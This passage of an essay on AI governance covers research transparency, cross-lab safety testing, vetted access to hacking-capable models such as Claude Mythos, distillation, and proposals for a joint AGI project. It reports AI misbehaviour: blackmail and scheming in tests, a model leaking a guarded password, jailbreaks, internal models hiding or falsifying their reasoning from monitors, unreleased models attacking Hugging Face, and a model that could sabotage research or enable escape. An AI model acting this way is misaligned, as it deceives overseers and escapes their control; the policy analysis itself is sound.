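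| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send information out | Allowed | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Banned | No new ones to leak |

The group says its members are not security experts and would like experts to improve on its estimates. It estimates that filtering would keep only another fifth of the algorithms from spreading, because researchers would go home each evening knowing the important ideas. Keeping the researchers on site would work better, but outsiders would then have to trust a few auditors with decisions that affect everyone.

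The paper considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret AI projects, so it accepts that some algorithms will leak. Under today's secrecy, officials deciding whether to ban a training method could consult few people with current knowledge besides employees of the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, academics and rival labs could check it. Secrecy has also limited METR's evaluators, who have had to justify their questions to the labs in advance and then let the labs redact the answers. This makes it hard to discover a risk that nobody thought to ask about. The paper also favors getting most progress from larger training runs, so that there are fewer new algorithms to leak.

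Their example of the effect on racing is the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, which researchers can read for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more capable but harder to monitor. Many researchers would like to avoid such models, yet each lab has a reason to work on them in case a rival does so first. Under total research transparency, every lab would see a rival's attempt, and a lab that succeeded would immediately share the benefit with its competitors, so neither fear of a rival nor hope of an advantage would justify the work.

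The argument for internal model transparency also applies to sharing research. If labs shared both, DeepMind could no longer benefit from Anthropic's model while keeping its own methods secret. But one reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* replied that the plan underrates the advantage of moving first. The lab with the most chips could use a new method before its rivals, even if they all learned of it on the same day. Labs would then have more reason to race for computing power, which is why the plan also regulates it. The same reader worried that people might use newly published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another pointed out that publication can't be reversed.

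The paper acknowledges two likely problems. Labs might avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they couldn't keep the results private. The leading companies and much of the US government would also probably oppose the plan, which asks the companies to give away their most valuable secrets and the country to give up part of its lead over China.

### Krier's objections and the reply

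Séb Krier, a policy specialist at an AI lab, wrote one of the longest criticisms of Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes all nine of his objections.

Krier thinks a detailed scenario makes a chain of doubtful assumptions look coherent, and that a plan for the whole economy allows too little trial and error. Except for a few risks such as engineered diseases, he would let societies deal with problems as they arise, as they always have. He adds that researchers learn about AI by building it, and that a pause at GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have left them knowing much less. The group answers that its plan provides ten more years for trial and error, with private companies choosing their own approaches and regulators banning only the most dangerous ones. It would also keep scaling up models, pausing only when they neared the limit of what people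 can control.

Krier's objection about state power is harder to answer. He argues that states have committed most of the worst abuses in history, and that Plan A gives them network taps on data centres and the means to shut down most training. The group replies that an American president can already coerce AI companies, and that publishing what the government sees would spread that power. This is a fair point about secrecy, but it doesn't show that a government would keep publishing once it had the taps. The group also concedes that more government involvement in AI is a real drawback if one expects governments to use it badly.

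Krier says that compulsory disclosure would discourage firms from inventing new algorithms. The group agrees but counts this as a benefit, because an algorithm can't be uninvented. He also objects that the group describes its plan as close to mandatory open source even though it would ban new open-weight models. The group answers that openness matters because it lets users check for hidden agendas, and that training code and data are easier to check than weights, which look like meaningless numbers. A commenter on the group's reply disagreed, saying they had more working methods for examining weights than for code and data. A member of the group then acknowledged that the passage was somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would stay in the closed database. Outsiders could examine that data only through AI systems, so they would have to trust those systems.

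The remaining objections are to the plan's assumptions about the world. Krier doubts that AI will transform the economy as fast as the group expects, that advanced AI will behave like a single agent with its own drives, and that China's government would let the public watch its regulators at work. He finds many of the plan's safety measures unremarkable because people are already developing them. The group replied that it expects many AI systems with different goals, and that China would want a deal because it is falling behind. Some readers thought the reply treated honest disagreements as misrepresentations. When one argued that companies and states would never accept total transparency, an author answered that Plan A could work with the filtered version.

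### Who settles a dispute

Even with everything in the open, the American and Chinese governments could disagree about the same evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports publishing more about how AI systems work, but objects that Plan A has no procedure for such disagreements. One occurs in the scenario itself in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

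According to the review, an agreement should limit what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system tries to do. Plan A specifies how each country could destroy the other's AI computing power but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that. Beijing would probably reject any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington, and vice versa.

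One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add, that it would welcome a better design, and that transparency with ad hoc bargaining would still be better than the present situation. The reviewer answered that governments might refuse to sign without more structure. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. The equivalent warning for AI would be a verdict from experts who often disagree. This seems the more serious problem for the plan, because the people deciding whether to join would be handing power over their economy to their rival.

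### Sharing only safety findings

A lab can still help if it shares only its safety research, rather than its models or methods. Bostrom worried about openness in general but thought openness about safety was probably good on balance. Labs don't need a treaty to share safety research, yet they keep some of it to themselves.

Labs often leave safety research unpublished simply because writing it up takes time and many results are small. They also have commercial reasons. Customers value reliability, so a lab with a better way to stop its agents from misbehaving may prefer to be the only one that has it. Self-driving car companies have kept crash data private partly for this reason. Publishing bad findings can also attract bad press. When Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, much of the coverage treated the behaviour as a flaw particular to Claude, although Anthropic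 was unusual mainly in publishing the tests. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which gives labs another reason to keep it private. Training on human feedback began as a way to make models follow people's wishes and then helped make chatbots a profitable product.

Sharing can also benefit the labs themselves. It saves them from repeating one another's work and may help prevent an accident at one lab that could bring public anger and new rules on all of them. But the market does little to encourage labs to share research on catastrophic risks. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but a catastrophe would affect everyone, regardless of which lab's products they used. A lab therefore gains few sales by doing this research and loses few by giving it away.

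In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of sharing. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both relaxed some outside safeguards that would have got in the way. OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

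- Conflicting instructions: the Claude models were the best at obeying their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test of guarding a secret password, both scored perfectly, as did o3.
- Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards: Claude generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini. Some of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.
- Made-up facts: Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more.
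- Scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim: o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

One failure shows why it helps to read the transcripts as well as the scores. Opus 4 recognised an attempt to steal a password, decided to keep the password secret, and then printed it while explaining why it wouldn't respond.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The reasoning model o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

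OpenAI said the results mostly confirmed its existing priorities, though Anthropic had also tried unusual situations that OpenAI's own tests didn't cover. OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the models, because each lab knew its own systems better and some of the attacks had been written with OpenAI's models in mind. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* quotes Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, asking how the industry could set a standard for such cooperation while competing for staff, users and billions of dollars.

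The exercise shows that rivals can examine each other's products without revealing how they made them. But it covered only models that anybody could already use, so it would not have caught a fault in an internal model like the one behind the July breakout. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results came out. The access that lets a rival test a model for safety also lets it study a competitor's product, and Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude in the same month that the two companies published their results.

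Labs have found it easier to cooperate against outsiders. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling information on attempts to distil their models, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Each benefits from catching Chinese developers that copy its models, and none has to show the others anything it would rather keep secret.

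## The case for restricting access to vetted users

Giving rivals access to a powerful model also makes it more likely to reach people who would misuse it. Supporters of restricted release think a lab with a dangerous new capability should first give it to those who defend against that danger, and should make it hard for anyone else to copy.

The argument is clearest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skill. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a browser helps the browser's developer fix it and helps a criminal exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal has the advantage. An attack may need only one working flaw, while the developer has to find most of them, write fixes and get millions of people to install them. A head start lets defenders do some of this work first, but it lasts only until somebody else builds or copies a comparable model.

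### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a small version with 124 million parameters straight away and larger ones in May and August. Meanwhile it let a few research partners study how people might misuse the full model. In November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

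Before then, in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity by calling a harmless model dangerous. The episode gave later labs the method of starting with a few trusted users and widening access as evidence comes in. But it is weak evidence that the method prevents harm, because GPT-2 probably couldn't have done much anyway.

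### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had a stronger case for caution in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

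Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent the model and $125 per million it produced. Google was also a launch partner, so at least one of Anthropic's rivals had access while the public did not. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

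The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Fixing flaws in open-source software went much more slowly. Mythos scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had barely begun, and that it was probably missing fixes that maintainers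 hadn't announced.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds something "fishy" in these figures and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's own update partly supports him, since it says many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. But it claims Mythos is better at finding the subtlest flaws and at turning flaws into working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute provides outside evidence for the claim about attacks, as it found Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks.

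Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of many of its findings. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but lets its author prove later that the document existed. The hashes should eventually show whether the flaws were real, but not whether another model could have found them.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were also given access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands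 of organisations and individuals would probably need tools this good, and it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

At least one such model arrived sooner. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September Anthropic warned that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of less than six months, and those who joined in June had less than four. Attackers can also work backwards from a fix to find the flaw, as Epoch's researchers did with Firefox, so a short head start helps most where the software's owner can find a flaw, repair it and update every copy quickly.

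### Letting more people in

Anthropic has since widened access without giving everyone the full model. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards that send some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. The safeguards also caught some legitimate security work.

In August Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos's work without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. A company can now scan its own code with a security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, so the customer can't ask Mythos for an attack. This reaches far more defenders than limiting access to a short list of partners would,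 but it can't help with tasks the product's designers didn't foresee.

Security teams that need the model itself can apply to a verification programme, which Anthropic divided into three levels of access in October. A similar programme covers researchers in the life sciences. Under the current terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, and charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

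OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started with a model that was already public. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or check that a fix works. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised practice attacks.

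OpenAI illustrates the difference between its levels of access with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary version refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and offers safer help, such as a tool for checking whether a system is affected. The version for vetted defenders writes a working demonstration of the exploit. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the attack against a live test server. Vetted users with access to the most permissive models need phishing-resistant logins, because anyone who stole their accounts would bypass the vetting.

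OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. In April, by contrast, Anthropic was holding back a model more capable than any it sold. Anthropic has since adopted an approach similar to OpenAI's, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 using the same underlying model but different safeguards.

### What a rival learns at each level

Restricting access to a model also limits how much rivals can learn about it.

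| Level of access | Who can use the model | What a rival can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside use | The lab's own staff | That a result is possible, if the lab announces it, plus whatever leaks or leaves with departing staff |
| Results only | Customers of a product that runs the model for a set task | What the finished work looks like for that task |
| Vetted users | Approved organisations, often with fewer safeguards | A great deal if the rival is approved or gets into an approved account; otherwise little |
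| Public interface | Anyone with an account | The answer to any question the safeguards allow, in bulk if the lab doesn't notice |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power | The whole finished model, but not the data or methods that produced it |

A lab that announces what its model can do gives competitors useful information, even if nobody outside the lab can use the model. When Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, every other lab learned that a model could do such work. A team that knows a goal is achievable can justify spending more to reach it.

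The restriction on Mythos covers dangerous uses in a few fields, and does less to stop rivals copying its general ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its strength in coding and reasoning, which any customer can use through Fable. A developer that distilled Fable's coding ability might therefore also get some of the hacking ability, without the safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by the large labs, warns that distillation in general can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. How much distillation helps a rival is disputed, but a lab that wants to keep its lead has reason to watch for it even among customers using the safeguarded version.

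### Sharing signs of distillation

A distiller needs a very large number of answers. If one lab closes the distiller's accounts, the distiller can turn to another, and if the distiller spreads its questions over several labs, each sees only part of the pattern. Labs can therefore detect more by sharing what they observe.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum in April to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the arrangement. The three companies founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023. Chinese state media took the arrangement as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", Semafor reported.

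The Forum already had a framework for such exchanges. In March 2025 its members, who also include Amazon and Meta, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways round their safeguards; threats, including who is trying to get unauthorised access and how; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use this information only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

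The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the agreement but doesn't mention distillation, signs of which would fit most naturally under threats. It calls the first year's results "promising" and says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples or figures.

Distillation has certainly continued. Ruberry reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of doing it on a wide scale in September, nearly six months after news of the arrangement came out. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. The arrangement may still have made distillation slower or more expensive. OpenAI's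 accusation could even be a sign that detection is improving. To judge, outsiders would need to know how many attempts the labs blocked and how much data got through first.

### Who chooses the users

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes another drawback of vetting. AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and a security firm without access may not be able to match a competitor that has it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The labs make money from the models they restrict, so a policy that protects the public can also benefit them commercially.

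Anthropic can answer that the alternatives in April were to give no defender a head start or to give attackers the model too. It has since admitted more organisations and opened an application process. At the launch, it also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. For now, an applicant that Anthropic rejects has to persuade it to reconsider or find another supplier.

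Governments can overrule the labs' choices. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the order gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government held every company to this standard.

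The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Foreign defenders had been among those who lost access, only days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing abroad. The dispute also exposed a weakness in offering the public a safeguarded version. Anthropic concedes that probably no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch them quickly. Some users may still reach capabilities that the restriction was meant to withhold.

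In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to be able to block a dangerous release, but only after qualified outsiders have tested the model and with protections against political favouritism. He would also require labs to guard their weights against theft. Vetting depends on this, because anyone who stole Mythos's weights could run the model without being vetted.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

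By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that even vetted access would be safe enough. The people who spoke to Mills said the strongest unreleased models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems had a technical solution, while others wanted to stop training new models.

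Under one proposal, companies would keep their frontier models in-house and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. This would extend the results-only approach that Anthropic uses for security software. Outsiders would benefit from the models' output, but no customer could direct a model to help build a weapon or collect its answers freely enough to copy it.

But a model can do harm without having outside users. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but any requirement that applies only at release would not cover models kept internal.

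The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to build its own successor. He compares keeping such a model for internal research to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it isn't safe to take to the park. A model that sabotaged research could corrupt the next model's training or leave that model a way to escape. In his view, the safety problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model do AI research.

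Patel's objection is persuasive about models that act against their makers' wishes, but less so about misuse. A public model has to withstand huge numbers of strangers, some of whom will keep trying to get its help making a weapon. A lab has far fewer staff and can check who they are, so it could reasonably give them a model that it withholds from the public, provided the model itself was trustworthy. The staff who spoke to Mills worried about whether the models they described were trustworthy, so Patel's objection holds for those models.

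Patel also expects labs to release less as AI progress speeds up. To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud companies, and train the model for tasks such as making slides, which don't help the lab's research. This work delays the next model. If a lab expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first, it may decide that today's sales aren't worth the delay. It might also fear that each release will provoke a backlash from workers whose jobs the model can do. The public would then see less and less of what AI can do, and power would concentrate in the leading lab even without a merger.

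The usual reply is that outsiders can learn about a model without using it. Embedded evaluators could examine it and report what they find, and a lab could publish test results. The public would then know more than it does now, but a few evaluators can't try as many different things as millions of users do. The lab would also keep its advantage, since reading about a rival's model doesn't speed up anyone's research.

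Patel would instead add a condition to Amodei's speed limit. A lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Labs could take as long as they needed to prepare safeguards, but the delay would hold up their own research as well as their sales. Under Amodei's version, a lab could keep the model private during the wait and then use it for research without ever releasing it.

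The rule would not give rival labs the same help that internal model transparency would. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to catch up while American labs waited. In that case, the public would get to know the model without seeing how well it could build other models, which is the ability the waiting period is meant to control.

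## The case for a single joint project

Rules about who may use a model don't stop labs from racing to build the next one. Some people propose ending the race by merging the leading labs into a single project. The merged lab could spend six months on safety without any of its former rivals overtaking it. Its researchers could pool safety work that they now do separately and partly in secret, and it would have one set of model weights to protect instead of three. But a merger only ends the race among the labs that join, so who belongs to the project matters as much as how it works.

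### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

One lab, OpenAI, has promised to do something like this in its Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

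Amodei, then at OpenAI, had pushed for this clause. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that keeping it was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger. In the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

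Even without a veto, the clause leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. It would also have to estimate a rival's chance of success, even though the rival's best model might not be public. Two labs could both have a better-than-even chance, and the clause doesn't specify which one OpenAI should assist, or whether OpenAI should stop competing if its own chances were slightly better. Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over chips, staff and weights. The Charter leaves all this to case-by-case agreements. The rival has promised nothing in return, so it could refuse the help, or accept it and give OpenAI no say over the result.

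### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, but it would be hard to enforce. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits the new company to publishing the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out that mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching commitment. Critics of the restructuring welcomed these commitments in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but concluded that the clause doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

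Six months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list that omits the clause. Euronews (2026) reported this as OpenAI giving up its promise to step aside. In the new principles, OpenAI does expect periods when it will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, since OpenAI could collaborate with a rival for a few months and then resume competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

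It is unclear whether anyone inside OpenAI has ever tried to invoke the clause. The board considered a merger in November 2023, just after it dismissed Altman. According to news reports at the time, it asked Amodei, who was running Anthropic, whether he would replace Altman and combine the two companies, and he declined both offers. But the approach came out of a leadership crisis, not a judgement that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

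If OpenAI tried to merge with a rival today, competition law and its own structure would both be obstacles. A sale or change of control needs the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. The directors' duties would depend on how they classified the decision. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They could therefore weigh the cost to investors of stepping aside for a rival only if they treated it as an ordinary business decision. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue.

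### Designs for a joint project

The Charter left the terms of a merger for later. Other proposals begin with the terms, and most give governments a leading role.

The strictest proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other attempts to do so. Companies could still build narrower systems. The proposal doesn't address the hardest part, which is getting countries to agree to the ban.

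In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought suggested a more commercial model, based on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 that built and owned a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in it and received votes in proportion to their shares. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61%, which gave the United States control. Its allies gained a stake and a service they couldn't easily have built themselves. Other countries could join later, and the shares changed as they did. An AGI project with this structure would let the United States lead without owning all of it.

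In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies. The allies would include the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies might include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, along with the chip firms Nvidia, ASML and TSMC. Belfield compares this to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led and its partners joined at three levels. A country's level reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got its aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

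A looser arrangement would leave the labs separate but put most frontier computing under joint control. Belfield describes a mechanism that could do this, in which chips start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. He proposes it mainly to make smuggled chips useless. A group of governments or labs that held most of the world's advanced chips could apply the same method to its own members, giving each a veto over the others' largest training runs.

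| Design | Members | Ownership | Who may use the models | Private labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multinational consortium | Countries that sign up and enforce the ban | Member states together | Members share the benefits | Limited to narrower AI |
| Intelsat-style body | The United States and its allies first, others later | Members, with votes based on shares | Customers in many countries, if it follows Intelsat | Could be shareholders or contractors |
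| Allied partnership | US allies and Western companies | Public and private partners | Partners, in an order that may depend on their contribution | Join the project, with remaining efforts folded in later |
| Joint control of computing | Whoever holds most advanced chips | Each member keeps its own | Each lab's own customers | Stay in business but need approval for big training runs |

Belfield also ranks an allied project against a private one and a purely national one. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding misuse and avoiding a race, but last for feasibility. He puts the national project first for security, because a single state can impose stricter controls on staff and buildings. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The allied project can only deliver its benefits if it starts, so its low rank for feasibility matters more than any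 of the others.

His case also depends on cost. He expected that by 2030 a leading training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. That could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so companies and governments would have reason to share the expense. Belfield warns that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made frontier models cheaper, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Companies might also raise the money themselves, as they have so far.

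### Faster inside, slower outside

Within a joint project, capabilities would spread between labs almost immediately. An engineer from one lab could use another lab's best model and look up which of that lab's experiments had failed. The project would therefore start ahead of any of its members, which is a problem if its purpose is to slow down. It would need a rule about the pace of development as well as a common budget.

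Outsiders would probably learn less from a single joint project than from competing labs. Labs release models partly to win customers from one another, and a project with no close competitor could wait longer to release its own. Departing staff would have no other frontier lab to join. Distillers could get access only through one company's accounts instead of several. Plan A's publication of nearly all research would reverse this effect, but a project that relied on secrecy for its lead would be unlikely to adopt that policy.

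Whether a joint project reduces the expected loss from theft depends on how much the labs' secrets overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three labs has a 10% chance of having its secrets stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is a 27% chance of a theft from at least one lab. If all three labs know much the same things, one theft is nearly as bad as three, so a single site with a 10% risk is safer. If they know entirely different things, a thief who breaks into the joint project gets three times as much as from any one lab. The expected loss is then the same as with separate labs, but a single theft exposes everything.

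A joint project would also attract more thieves and have more insiders who knew everything, so it would need to be more secure than today's labs. That may not be difficult. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Governments have far more experience than companies in guarding secrets from other states.

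The biggest danger is that the project provokes a rival. Belfield imagines the United States going ahead without its allies, who then build their own project with the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks the allies would much prefer to join an American project, and doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American protection from China. But the possibility of a rival, even if unlikely, gives the allies some bargaining power, because they could withhold supplies that the United States needs.

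Most of these designs would leave China out. Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has too many military uses and the risk of espionage is too high. Satellite cooperation split in a similar way when the Soviet Union and eight other communist countries founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A Western project with a government budget and the best researchers from every American lab might provoke China regardless of what its founders said about safety.

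### Power, independent checks and shared mistakes

The most common objection to merging is that too few people would control too much. In his new principles, Altman favours a future in which power is spread among the public over one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. A single project would concentrate control even further. Altman has a commercial reason to prefer that OpenAI stay independent, but the concern doesn't depend on his motives. Today a customer, government or employee who distrusts one lab can go to another, and a single project would remove that option.

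Belfield replies that a joint project should be compared with the alternatives. If frontier AI becomes too expensive for all but the largest companies and governments, power will be concentrated anyway. He would rather have several democracies watching one another than leave the decisions to one company or one president. Shared control makes some abuses harder, but it protects member countries more than it protects outsiders. For example, twelve governments might stop one member from using AI against the other eleven and still agree to use it against a country outside the group.

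Supporters therefore propose sharing the benefits with countries that stay out. Under Belfield's wider plan, an International AI Agency would monitor safety and promote AI research and access. Only countries that accepted its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This follows the bargain over nuclear power, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for promised help with civilian uses. Governments would get an immediate benefit in exchange for not starting a rival project.

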